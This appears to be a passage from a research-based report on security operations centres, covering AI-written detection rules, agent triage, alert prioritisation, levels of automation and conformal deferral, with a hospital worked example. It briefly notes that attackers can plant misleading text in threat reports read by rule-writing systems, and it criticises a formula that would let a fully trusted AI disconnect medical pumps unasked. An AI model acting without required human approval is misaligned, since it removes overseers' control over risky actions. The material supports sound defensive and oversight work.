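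| Selection | One account opens more than 100 scans in an hour between 22:00 and 06:00 |
| Filter | Accounts of radiologists on the night shift |
| Condition | Raise an alert if the selection matches and the filter does not |

*Sigma-Hunter* lists several reasons why a correctly written rule can still be useless, including noisy conditions, missing filters and the wrong log source. If the hospital's archive logged each login but not the scans that the account opened, this rule would never raise an alert, and staff might assume that nothing was wrong.

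The engineers therefore run the draft on the past 30 days of logs. It detects the theft through the billing clerk's account, but it also matches 630 harmless events, or 21 a day. Of these, 600 are the new scan viewer's overnight transfers. Excluding all 200 computers that run the viewer would make the rule miss an intruder on any of them, so the engineers exclude only the service account that makes the scheduled transfers. This leaves one false alert a day, which takes an analyst about ten minutes. The rule would still miss an intruder who took over the service account, but that is a much smaller gap.

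One past theft is weak evidence that the rule catches attacks, so staff copy some dummy scans at night in the way the report describes and check that the rule matches. For the first week after deployment, the rule only records its matches. If these look reasonable, the engineers turn on its alerts and record who wrote the rule and why.

### How well language models write rules

Language models can now attempt every step of writing a detection rule, up to deployment. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues' AutoSigma extracts the attack from a report, fills in missing details from ATT&CK and a US government database of software vulnerabilities, and splits the attack into single actions. For each action, it picks the most similar of more than 3,600 existing Sigma rules as a template. One language model then drafts a rule and another critiques it, and this repeats until the draft passes.

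Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues tested AutoSigma on 20 blog posts about cloud attacks, each paired with human-written rules. They measured correctness partly by checking whether software could convert each generated rule into a working query. With an OpenAI model, every rule passed this check. They measured coverage against the human-written rules. Full coverage, which requires equivalent detection logic, was 83%, and partial coverage, which requires only a shared ATT&CK technique, was 97%. With a small local model, 78% of the rules were valid and full coverage was 75%.

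None of the seven measures in this comparison counts the harmless events a rule would flag. AutoSigma wrote an average of 21 rules per report, of which 12 had no human-written counterpart, and the researchers treat these 12 as extra coverage. If each of the 12 produced one false alert a day at the hospital, analysts would spend two hours a day on false alerts from a single report's rules.

Other evaluations compare the text of the rules or run them on logs. *RulePilot* (2025) does both. It measures how closely the wording of a generated rule matches an official one, has a language model rate the rules, and calculates precision and recall from the log entries each rule retrieves. Precision and recall are far more informative than the other two measures. If a model set the hospital's threshold at 1,000 scans instead of 100, the text would be almost identical, but the rule would miss the theft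 of several hundred scans through the billing clerk's account.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) tests an agent that writes rules for detecting malicious emails at Sublime Security, an email security company. The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's library, gave the agent an email that the missing rule would have caught, and compared the rule it wrote with the one they had removed. Removing the rule kept the agent from copying it, which is a risk when a system writes rules from templates.

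Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of the whole route from threat report to working detection. The team used 37 public reports and detection references to stage attacks on isolated systems, and collected one to three days of logs that also contained harmless activity. Each agent had to find the relevant report, identify the ATT&CK techniques, explore the logs, and write both a Sigma rule and a working query. The quality of the final detection made up 65% of the score. Software checked every log entry the query returned against patterns from the staged attack, so harmless entries lowered the score. A separate language model rated the Sigma rule, mostly on whether it was specific enough to limit false alerts.

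The best of 16 model configurations scored 0.637 out of 1. The average was 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but only 0.282 for cloud attacks, which had several steps and left traces in different logs. No configuration averaged more than 0.62 even for naming the techniques, a score calculated by dividing the number of correct techniques named by the number of different techniques either named or expected. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Three days of logs are also too few to show how a rule performs through a month of normal changes, such as the hospital's late billing shifts.

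Specialists are more critical of generated rules than the validity scores suggest. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to assess rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. The larger language models consistently wrote valid rules, but the experts considered the rules only partly deployable because they were often too general, and 12% of cases contained faulty logic. The experts preferred to use the models for drafting and checking. They were a small group, drawn from 137 people contacted, but their judgement fits the CTI-REALM scores. A hospital could reasonably let a model draft its rules if engineers still test each one on the hospital's own logs.

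### Changing an agent without retraining it

A language-model agent can adapt while the underlying model stays the same. People can rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. They can also give it stored corrections from analysts, or similar closed cases found by a software search, to read before it handles an alert.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou use the first two methods in an agent they describe in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop at NDSS, a security research conference. They built the agent around the tasks they did as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. It runs an open-weight model on the SOC's own computers because the SOC's data must not leave its network. When an alert arrives, the agent plans its steps, searches logs, looks up addresses in outside databases and drafts a report for an analyst to review. Analysts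 can edit its instructions from the chat window.

One alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent relied on the alert's label and on bad ratings for the sender's address, called the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the web server. An analyst told it to check the actual traffic. The agent then found that the request was for an ordinary image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which resembled a database command. It changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The agent's published instructions include a general version of this lesson, telling it to inspect the content of web traffic and question whether the alert's label fits.

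New tools change the evidence an agent can find. The university's agent could look up which device had used an address and who owned that device. Instructions about rollouts would not help the hospital's agent much unless the hospital also connected it to the IT department's change record, where it could find that the pharmacy computer was not part of the scan viewer rollout.

Banstola and colleagues timed eight real tickets, each handled once by hand and once with the agent. They alternated the order because whoever handles a ticket for the second time already knows something about it. The paper puts the average saving at about 40%, but its listed times add up to slightly less:

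| Order of work | Total by hand | Total with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (four tickets) | 63.6 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 56% |
| Agent first (four tickets) | 41.6 minutes | 39.9 minutes | 4% |
| All eight tickets | 105.1 minutes | 67.7 minutes | 36% |

Familiarity with the ticket clearly made a large difference. Its effect should roughly cancel out over all eight tickets only if the two groups were equally hard, but one ticket in the second group needed a long manual decoding step. The people who built the agent also did the timing, which Banstola and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias. The result suggests that the agent saves time on routine tickets, but how much time is very uncertain. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent improves with experience, since learning from past tickets is still future work.

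### Learning what analysts have never written down

Albanese and colleagues want agents to learn analysts' tacit knowledge, the things they know from experience but have never put into words. For example, an analyst at the hospital may recognise the odd traffic that one old scanner sends after every power cut, although nobody has documented it. Under the plan, a researcher trained in anthropology works alongside the analysts and notes what they check and why. The system records the analysts' conversations with the agent, and the researcher reviews these records before anyone uses them to change the agent.

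This review could filter out obvious mistakes, but it may not catch a habit that everyone in the SOC shares. Albanese and colleagues recognise that an agent could reinforce the biases of the analysts who teach it. They also want teaching the agent to take analysts almost no extra effort. That is sensible in a busy SOC, but it means the agent often won't learn the reason for a decision.

The prototype was much simpler than the plan. It used a locally run model to investigate ten real tickets from a university SOC, and the researchers compared its findings with a manual investigation of each. It found relevant threat intelligence for eight tickets. In the other two, it sometimes invented internet addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, looked them up, and wrote incorrect reports based on the results. The researchers could trace these errors because the system logged every lookup. The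 prototype had no automatic way to learn from analysts' feedback, so the main idea remains untested. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou also co-wrote the paper, so the two studies aren't independent evidence that such agents work.

There is some evidence that written guidance helps a model without retraining. In the Microsoft study, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a small model stored notes written by human experts, including a recommended workflow, query tips and rule templates. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, and its score for identifying ATT&CK techniques doubled. Its score for running and refining queries did not change, so the notes seem to have supplied missing knowledge without teaching the model to check and improve its queries.

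### Corrections that reach too far

Suppose a technician from the hospital's infusion pump supplier logs in at 03:00 to install a planned update. The agent escalates the alert, and an analyst closes it with the comment "Night logins by the pump supplier are normal," which the agent stores. Two months later, an attacker with the supplier's password logs in at 03:00 and opens the scan archive. The analyst meant only logins to the pumps, but the comment doesn't include that limit, so the agent may dismiss the new alert.

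*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) measures how badly a revision can generalise. Its agent triages alerts using a written guide, which a language model revises from analysts' past verdicts. In each round, the model sees five alerts, mostly ones the agent got wrong, and edits the guide to correct the mistakes. In one run on alerts about possible password theft, two revisions got all five of their alerts right but were only 22% and 21% accurate on the full set of 100. Using the second revision, the agent escalated 79 of the 92 alerts that analysts had dismissed.

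An earlier revision in the same run made the opposite mistake. It added an exception for trusted software, which raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but led the agent to dismiss two of the eight alerts that analysts had escalated. Small changes in wording can therefore have large effects in either direction. The system tests promising revisions on all 100 alerts and releases one only if the agent, using that revision, escalates every alert that the analysts did. If no revision passes, people continue to triage the alerts. The final guide in this run passed with 91% accuracy.

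That check covers only past alerts. Chen, Long and Wang also tested the guides on 150 later alerts for each of four kinds of attack. The agent again escalated every alert that analysts had escalated for three of the kinds, and an average of 81% for the fourth. One of the three perfect results rests on five escalated alerts, and an agent that missed one in five would still catch all five about a third of the time. For password theft, average accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, mainly because new legitimate programs had appeared. Most of the errors were harmless alerts that the agent sent to analysts, so the new programs gave analysts more to review but did not hide attacks.

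The researchers compared their method with ACE, which keeps adding rules to a growing list. ACE's lists were between 18,000 and 58,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The guides from the researchers' method stayed below 8,000 tokens, which an analyst can realistically read and edit. ACE also missed more of the later attacks in three of the four tests. The length of its lists may not be the reason, because ACE was not required to escalate everything that analysts had escalated.

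Chen, Long and Wang also propose rebuilding the guide from recent alerts whenever it becomes outdated, because old verdicts can mislead. For example, an address that once needed escalation may be harmless after the firewall blocks it. But a guide built only from recent alerts could lose what analysts learned from a rare attack last year, just as a retrained detector can stop detecting old malware.

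### Comparison with retraining

The main advantage of rules and written instructions over retraining is that people can examine and reverse one change at a time. Retraining changes many of a detector's internal values at once, so engineers usually have to judge the new version by its results and, if it is worse, restore the whole previous version.

| Revision | What people can inspect | How they can undo it | Typical failure |
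|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The exact conditions | Withdraw the rule | A filter hides real attacks |
| Instruction | The wording, but not how the model will apply it | Restore the old wording | The agent applies it too widely |
| Stored correction | The comment and the case behind it, if the system keeps both | Delete the comment | It affects unrelated cases |
| Retrieved past case | The old case and its verdict | Remove the case from the store | The agent repeats an old mistake |
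| New tool | The tool's answers, if the system logs them | Disconnect the tool | The tool returns wrong or incomplete data |
| Retrained detector | Training examples and test results | Restore the previous version | It misses attacks that it used to catch |

Retraining remains important because it can pick up patterns across thousands of cases that nobody could write as a rule, and it doesn't depend on someone describing the attack first. Rules and instructions suit changes that people can explain, especially urgent ones, but their reliability depends on their sources. AutoSigma, for example, assumes that threat reports are authentic, although attackers can plant misleading text. A faulty rule from a supplier can also reach many organisations at once.

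Being able to delete a stored correction helps only if someone notices the mistakes it causes. In the REFINE system, the prompt that produces the guide requires every exception to state when it applies, when it doesn't, and what takes priority if there is evidence of an attack. The hospital's analyst could similarly limit the supplier comment to the pumps and the night of the update. Before saving the comment, the SOC could run the agent on past alerts with and without it, and an analyst could review every verdict that changed.

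## What it means for analysts to set priorities

The revisions described so far change how well a system recognises attacks, but they don't determine which attacks the hospital should deal with first, because that also depends on what it could lose. Four terms distinguish these questions, although security products often combine them into a single label such as "high".

Severity describes how harmful a type of attack usually is, and whoever writes a detection rule normally sets it without knowing where the rule will run. Likelihood, which the threat estimate measures, is the chance that a particular alert is a real attack. Risk combines that chance with the loss the attack would cause in the organisation. Priority is the alert's place in the queue, so it also depends on what else is waiting and how many analysts are on shift.

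The likelihood that an alert is a real attack and the loss that attack would cause depend on different information. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) relates confidence in an alert to factors such as the detection method, its training data and the novelty of the attack, and relates impact to the organisation's infrastructure and business. A detection rule for password guessing might have the same severity on every computer in a hospital, but a successful guess would do far more damage on the server that holds patient records than on a test server.

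Severity alone is a poor guide to priority. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that orders the queue of incidents (groups of related alerts) in Microsoft Defender, a security product. Tens of thousands of customers use this feature. To test it, security researchers read the full queues of 1,000 customer organisations, without seeing any software's ranking, and picked the incidents that most deserved attention. On average, a queue sorted by severity had 52.1% of the researchers' top ten in its own top ten, compared with 9.5% for random order and 92.8% for Microsoft's system.

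### A rule for spending analysts' time

Let p be the threat estimate, L the loss from a missed attack and c the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose the ten minutes an analyst spends on an alert cost the hospital $15. One alert, on a test server, has a 30% chance of being real, and a missed attack there would cost $2,000. Another, on the patient-record server, has a 2% chance of being real, but a missed attack there would cost $200,000.

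| Alert | p | L | p × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | 30% | $2,000 | $600 |
| Patient-record server | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 |

Both alerts justify a review. If there is time for only one, the analyst should open the patient-record alert, even though it is fifteen times less likely to be real.

Analysts nearly always have too little time to review every alert that is worth reviewing. The average alert in the hospital's queue has about a 1% chance of being real, so even on a test server its expected loss is about $20, which is more than the $15 a review costs. Almost the whole queue is therefore worth reviewing, but analysts can open only 288 of the day's 10,098 alerts. They have to rank alerts by expected loss (p × L) and start at the top. If the last alert they reach scores $300, everything below it waits, although many of those reviews would be worth more than they cost. The gap between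 $300 and $15 also gives managers a rough idea of what extra analysts would be worth.

The rule assumes that all reviews take equally long. If the patient-record alert needed 80 minutes and the test-server alert five, reviewing the test-server alert would address $120 of expected loss per minute, compared with $50 for the patient-record alert, so the analyst should review it first. L should also include only the loss that a review can still prevent, which may be small if the intruder has already taken the data. Finally, the rule gives a certain loss of $4,000 the same weight as a 2% chance of losing $200,000. A hospital may reasonably worry more about the rare, large loss, in which case it should raise L for such losses.

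Managers who object to putting a price on harm to patients can use points instead of dollars, as long as they measure analysts' time in the same points. Either way, the values must be finite. If the damage from a missed threat were infinite, every alert would be infinitely important and analysts couldn't choose between them. Ndichu and colleagues describe that damage as unbounded, which is a good reason to be cautious about closing alerts automatically, but analysts can't take it literally when they set priorities.

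### Dividing the rule between people and software

The rule defines analysts' control of priorities fairly precisely. The system may revise p, while people set L, c and the exceptions. An exception overrides the score. For example, the hospital might require a person to review every alert on an infusion pump, or let only its staff decide whether to disconnect clinical equipment.

Exceptions are necessary because a high L does little to keep an alert high in the queue when p is too low. If the system cut its estimate for the patient-record alert from 2% to 0.2%, the alert's score would fall from $4,000 to $400, below the test server's score. Analysts would then open the test-server alert first, even though nobody had changed the value of patient records.

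The hospital also needs to decide which people have the final say on each value. Ndichu and colleagues cite research documenting disagreements over priorities between analysts and their managers, and a clinical engineer probably knows better than either what happens when a pump stops.

Two public schemes for ranking software vulnerabilities handle likelihood and local value differently. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Every organisation gets the same number and has to judge for itself what the affected computer is worth. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree. Staff answer questions about whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how exposed the system is and how an attack would harm the organisation's work or people's safety, and the answers lead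 to an action such as deferring the repair or making it at once. Both schemes concern flaws to repair, not alerts to investigate, but they show that an organisation can keep p separate from L or bring local value into the decision without multiplying anything.

People can have control at three levels, and having it at one doesn't guarantee it at the others:

| Control over | What people decide | Example at the hospital | How long it lasts |
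|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | Whether to open, close or move it | An analyst opens a pump alert before a higher-scoring one | Until the alert is closed |
| Standing values | L, c and the exceptions | Managers double L for the scan archive | Until someone changes the value |
| Learning | Which decisions the system may learn from, and what it may revise | Closures without an investigation don't count as evidence | As long as the system uses what it learned |

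Microsoft's system illustrates the difference. It scores each incident by its components, such as the detector that raised it, the attack technique and any critical asset involved. A component adds more to the score if it has been rare across customers' incidents in the past 30 days, and each repetition adds less than the last. Microsoft's security researchers can then multiply the weight of any component by between 0.1 and 2, mainly to reduce the influence of components they know to be noisy. Without these adjustments or a limit on the number of rare components per alert, the ranking contained 78.6% of the experts' top ten. The adjustments alone raised this to 90.3%. Human judgement thus makes the ranking considerably more accurate, but that judgement comes from the vendor rather than the hospital.

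Freitas and colleagues have built and tested a way for customers to add their own preferences, but Microsoft has not switched it on. An analyst would mark a component to be shown more or less often, and six marks in the same direction would double or halve its weight, the maximum change allowed. This limit would stop a few hasty clicks from burying a whole class of attacks, but it would also prevent the hospital from expressing how much it cares about patient records. The hospital values its record server at 100 times its test server, while marks could change the ratio between two components' weights by at most a factor of four.

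Analysts can currently re-sort the queue or open any incident, but they have little control over the values that determine the default order. They kept that order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. Freitas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people use the ranking, not as proof that it makes them more productive. It is also weak evidence that the ranking matches each customer's priorities, since analysts may keep the default without knowing which incidents it ranks low. Of 17 customers surveyed, ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partly did, and one said they didn't.

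### Three hard cases

Suppose that an alert on a hospital ward printer has a 1% chance of being real and that a missed attack would cost $5,000. Multiplying the two gives the alert a score of $50. That justifies a $15 review, but the analysts start with the highest scores and run out of time at $300, so they close the printer alerts unread at the end of each shift. A system that learns from closures may treat them as evidence that the alerts are harmless and lower the estimated chance to 0.01%, which reduces the score to 50 cents. The following year the hospital hires more analysts, who can now review everything above $40. They should be reviewing the printer alerts, but the lowered score has put those alerts at the bottom of the queue.

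The analysts decided what to do with each alert, and nobody changed L, but they lost control over what the system learned. They dismissed printer alerts without review to save time, and the system treated those dismissals as evidence that the alerts were benign. To prevent this, the hospital can record "not reviewed" separately from "benign" and let the system learn only from alerts that someone investigated, although it will then have no verdicts on printer alerts to learn from.

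Criminals start sending the hospital's staff a new kind of malicious email, which produces 400 alerts in one day. Each alert has a 5% chance of being real and an L of $20,000, so each scores $1,000. The patient-record alert still ranks above them at $4,000, but analysts no longer have time for the $600 test-server alert or nearly anything else they would normally open. Under the definition above, people are still in control, because the estimates rose for a good reason and the order follows from the hospital's own values.

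That answer is defensible but incomplete. The hospital probably chose its values with ordinary days in mind. The rule also scores each alert as if it were the only one of its kind, but an analyst who has opened ten of the emails may already know most of what they could learn from the other 390. Grouping the emails into one incident would free most of the day's reviews for other alerts. The hospital could also reserve 40 reviews a day for clinical equipment. But staff will think of doing so only if they can see which alerts went unreviewed because of the campaign, so control over standing values requires some view of those alerts.

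A ranking based on rarity can cause the opposite problem. If a campaign spreads across many of Microsoft's customers, its components become common and count for less. Under the published formula, a component that went from one in 1,000 incidents to one in 50 would lose about 43% of its rarity weight. The campaign might then move down the hospital's queue just as the attacks became more frequent, again without anyone deciding that they mattered less.

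**The path to a critical machine.** Software that maps the network discovers that the test server stores a password for the patient-record server. If an intruder on the test server has a 10% chance of reaching the records before anyone intervenes, a missed attack there costs far more than $2,000:

L = $2,000 + 0.10 × $200,000 = $22,000

A 30% alert on the test server now scores $6,600 and moves ahead of the patient-record alert. The system has in effect raised L, which under the definition only people set. The hospital's values have not changed, since losing the records would still cost $200,000. But L combines a value (what the loss of the records would cost) with a fact (how easily an intruder can get from one machine to the other), and software may well detect the fact before people do.

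The definition should therefore say that people decide how much each final harm matters, and that the system may estimate the paths that lead to those harms if it shows evidence someone can check. Links between alerts can supply some of that evidence. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites an argument that graphs of related alerts can help analysts detect threats they would miss by examining each alert alone. A login that uses the password from the test server could be one such threat.

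A single score can easily mix the value with the fact. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring an asset's importance from four components: unusual configuration, blast radius (how far the damage would spread), the importance of its data and its role in the business. Blast radius is a fact, but the business role is closer to a value, and the system partly infers it from names, tags and ownership records. A server with missing or wrong tags could therefore score far too low. Such a system could save the hospital work by drafting L for thousands of machines, but someone responsible should confirm the figures for the most important ones.

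### Written priorities and inferred ones

People can read written priorities, dispute them and find out who approved them, but producing them takes work. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that organisations without an inventory of their assets are unlikely to benefit from advanced prioritisation. Even with an inventory, staff may forget a system or struggle to say whether a pump controller is worth five or fifty times as much as a printer.

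The alternative is to infer priorities from what analysts have done. This takes no extra effort from them, keeps up as priorities change and can capture knowledge that nobody has written down. But under the rule, closing an alert without investigating it shows at most that p × L seemed too small to justify the time. The decision alone doesn't reveal whether the analyst thought the alert was harmless, the machine unimportant or the shift too busy.

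Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT), a system at the security company Sophos, infers priorities in this way. Sophos's analysts monitor many customers' networks, and when an alert seems worth pursuing they place it in an investigation, which they send to the customer with suggested actions. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, explain how the system predicts whether an analyst would do so:

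1. It assigns the alert to a category, based on the detector and rule that produced it or on its title.
2. It calculates how often analysts investigated alerts in that category over the past day, week and month, both for this customer and for all customers. It does the same for the accounts, computers and other entities that the alert names.
3. It adds other details, including how long ago the category last appeared and how late in an attack such behaviour usually comes.
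4. A trained model turns all this into a probability that an analyst would investigate.
5. The system closes alerts below a threshold and ranks the rest for analysts.

Suppose analysts investigated 6 of the hospital's 200 alerts about unfamiliar logins in the past month, a rate of 3%. If they then investigate 5 of today's first 10, the one-day rate is 50%, and the next such alert will probably score higher. The system can therefore follow the analysts' decisions within minutes, without retraining.

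Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one per customer per week. Sophos estimated this rate by sending analysts a sample, spread across all categories, of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed. In all but two cases, the attack behind a missed alert also produced other alerts that the system handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues attribute both exceptions to analysts' labelling mistakes.

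In live use, the system saved analysts a lot of work with a low measured rate of missed alerts. But that rate measures agreement with Sophos's analysts, and Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that outside analysts may lack knowledge of a customer's business. The system also has no input for the stated value of an asset. If the hospital moved patient records onto its old test server, L would immediately rise a hundredfold, but AACT could keep closing alerts there because analysts had rarely investigated them before. Analysts would see only a sample of those alerts, so their new decisions might take a while to correct AACT's behavior.

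AACT would partly avoid the printer problem because it leaves unresolved alerts out of its investigation rates, so a printer alert that is still waiting doesn't count as harmless. But if analysts close the printer alerts in bulk without investigating them, Sophos labels them benign, and the problem returns.

The hospital could combine the two approaches by letting such a system rank most alerts and keeping a written list of twenty machines whose alerts it may never close. That list would be much easier to maintain than a value for every machine, and it would cover the cases where a wrong inference could do the most harm. Multiplying AACT's probability by L would be less sound, because analysts already consider value to some extent when they decide what to investigate, so the product would count it twice.

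### Asking a language model for priorities

A general-purpose language model has no information about the hospital's written priorities or its analysts' past decisions unless someone supplies it. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Gloucestershire, tested models without this information. The researchers staged attacks and harmless activity on a small laboratory network and selected 178 alerts. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then judged whether each alert was real and rated its priority as low, medium, high or critical.

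Most of the models recognised more than 90% of the real attacks, but they were poor at assigning priority. GPT-4.1 had the best average F1 score across the four priority levels, at only 32.4%. Three models identified none of the 12 medium alerts. Olmo 3 rated all 30 high and critical alerts as urgent, but it also rated 123 of the other 148 as urgent. No model assigned the correct level to more than half of the alerts, whereas labelling every alert "low" would have been right 76% of the time.

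These scores are a limited measure of how well the models set priorities. The "correct" priority was the severity level already assigned by Wazuh, the open-source tool that collected the alerts. Rieger and colleagues chose this standard because it is reproducible and many SOCs start from such levels. But at least 62 of the 104 real attacks had the level "low", so a model that rated a real attack as urgent would often have been marked wrong. The models also saw each alert alone, with a brief instruction and no information about how important any machine was. The study therefore shows that the models were poor at reproducing one tool's severity labels, which is a different task from applying an organisation's priorities.

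Newer models might score higher on the same test, but the score would still measure agreement with severity labels. A more useful experiment would give a model the hospital's values and then change them. If staff raised L tenfold for the infusion pumps, pump alerts should move up the queue, but the model's estimates of which alerts are real should stay the same.

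## When the system decides and when it asks an analyst

Stated priorities determine which alerts matter most to the hospital, but not which decisions its software may make alone. The hospital might let software close printer alerts and still want a person to approve anything that affects an infusion pump. People can control such decisions before the system acts, while it acts or afterwards. Researchers often call these arrangements having a human in, on or out of the loop, respectively.

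With approval before action, the system proposes a step, such as isolating the patient-record server, and waits for an analyst to agree. Under supervision, the system acts at once, and an analyst can interrupt or reverse the action. For example, it might isolate a physiotherapy laptop and notify the analyst, who reconnects the laptop if the alarm was false. With review afterwards, the system finishes the work before people check its decisions. They might check a sample of the printer alerts it closed last week.

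Requiring an analyst's approval can prevent a harmful action, but an attack continues while the system waits for an answer. Supervision helps only if the analyst can notice a mistake and undo it before it does serious harm. A patient may be injured if a pump controller is offline for ten minutes, while losing a laptop for that long is only a nuisance. Reviewing decisions afterwards can keep a mistake from recurring, but it comes too late to stop an attack that the system wrongly dismissed.

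### Levels of autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels of autonomy for SOC work, modelled on the levels that car engineers use for automated driving:

| Level | What the system does | What analysts do | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects records | Handle every alert and response by hand | An analyst reads the archive's logs and blocks an address |
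| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends steps | Make every decision | The system flags a login and an analyst resets the password |
| 2 | Prepares responses and runs routine ones | Approve critical actions | The system asks before isolating the patient-record server |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks alone | Supervise and handle exceptions | The system isolates infected laptops and reports each one |
| 4 | Runs detection, containment and recovery | Audit decisions and set policy | The system stops an extortion attack overnight and restores files |

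At level 2, analysts approve critical actions. At level 3, they supervise the system, and at level 4 they review its actions afterwards. A SOC can use several levels at once. Mohsin and colleagues suggest high autonomy for blocking a known malicious address and low autonomy for investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

They also give a formula for autonomy, A:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

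C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1. Each organisation chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose the hospital sets both to 0.5 and rates the task of disconnecting pump controllers at C = 0.4 and R = 1. With T = 0.5, A is 0.65, which falls between the ranges for level 2 (0.4 to 0.6) and level 3 (0.7 to 0.8). With T = 1, A is 1 however risky the task is, so a fully trusted system could disconnect pumps without asking anyone. Trust depends partly on how well the system explains its decisions, so better explanations could increase its autonomy even if the decisions were no more accurate. The formula is useful as a list of factors to consider, but the hospital shouldn't use it to set the level of autonomy.

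The supporting evidence comes from attack exercises on a simulated seaport, where Mohsin and colleagues gave the defenders CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's language models. It started at level 1, and analysts allowed it more autonomy as they came to trust it, up to level 3 for some low-risk tasks. The share of false positives reportedly fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts also had to reverse some blocks that CyberAlly imposed by mistake.

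CyberAlly probably helped, but the exercises don't show which level suits which task, because the same task wasn't compared at different levels. CyberAlly was also trained on data from the same series of exercises, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar network.

Better evidence would come from records of one task in one organisation. Suppose the hospital runs laptop isolation at level 2 for several months, and analysts check 400 requests and find that all were justified. The true error rate is then probably below about 0.75% (3/400, a rule of thumb for 95% confidence). That may be low enough to move laptop isolation to level 3, since an analyst can easily reconnect a laptop. This record provides almost no evidence about pumps, and it is weak evidence even about laptops if analysts approved the requests without really checking them.

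### Deferral by confidence

A level of autonomy usually covers a whole task, but some cases within it are much harder than others. Deferral lets the system hand individual cases to an analyst instead of deciding them. In the simplest version, the system decides a case itself if its confidence is above a threshold and defers otherwise.

This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of alerts with a threat estimate of 2% turn out to be real attacks. The threshold also has to reflect the cost of mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) criticises the common practice of stating confidence without accounting for the fact that a missed attack usually costs far more than a false alarm. At the hospital, where a review costs $15, the loss figures from the previous section would justify closing test-server alerts below 0.75% but patient-record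 alerts only below 0.0075%, so the two need separate thresholds. The patient-record threshold would also be hard to check, because even at that threshold only about one alert in 13,000 would be real.

A threshold does not catch mistakes the system is confident about. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which four classifiers vote on an alert's priority and the system defers to an analyst if fewer than three agree. On one dataset, this version gave the right priority to 60% of the critical alerts it processed, while the classifiers without deferral were right about 62.4% of all critical alerts. The simulated analyst never made mistakes, so at least three classifiers must have agreed on every wrong priority that remained.

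### Conformal calibration

Engineers can also use past labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within a set limit. This is called conformal calibration. Suppose the hospital has records of 999 alerts that turned out to be real attacks, and wants its system to close no more than 1% of attacks automatically:

1. Engineers score all 999 alerts with the current detector, which must not have trained on them.
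2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They set the closing threshold at the tenth-lowest score.
4. The system closes a new alert only if it scores below that threshold.

If a new attack comes from the same mix as the 999 past ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among theirs. Only ten of those positions are below the tenth-lowest score, so the chance that the system closes the attack is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. With n past attacks and a limit of β on that chance, engineers use the kth-lowest score, where k is β(n + 1) rounded down. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 past attacks; with 50, k is zero and the system isn't allowed to close anything.

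The method doesn't require accurate probabilities. If the detector separates attacks from harmless activity poorly, the limit still holds, but the system decides fewer cases by itself. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) describes a common form in which the system produces a set of plausible labels for each case. The system proceeds automatically if the set contains one label and sends the case to a person if it contains several.

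*Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the idea to alerts with two error budgets. One, α, limits the share of benign alerts that the system escalates automatically, and the other, β, limits the share of real attacks that it closes. The system escalates alerts with high scores, closes those with low scores and leaves those in between to analysts. In a simulated SOC with both budgets at 1%, it made 73.7% of decisions automatically, with error rates of 0.99% and 1.01%. About half of the alerts it deferred were real attacks, so analysts received the hardest cases.

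For the hospital's 10,098 daily alerts, the same budgets would let the system close about one of the 99 real attacks and escalate about 100 harmless alerts. If it deferred the same share as in the simulation, analysts would receive about 2,650 alerts a day, nine times as many as they can review. The actual number would depend on how well the hospital's detector separates real attacks from harmless alerts.

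The 1% limit is also an average over all attacks. If attacks on pumps made up 1% of the total, the system could close the alerts for all of them and stay within the limit. The hospital could calibrate pump alerts separately, but it would need at least 99 past attacks on pumps and probably has none. Requiring a person to review every pump alert would protect the pumps much better.

The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix and their order doesn't matter. A new kind of attack can break this assumption. If thieves start copying scans through the hospital's own viewer, their activity may look so ordinary that every alert it triggers scores below the old threshold. The system would then close all of these alerts, even though the limit was still set at 1%.

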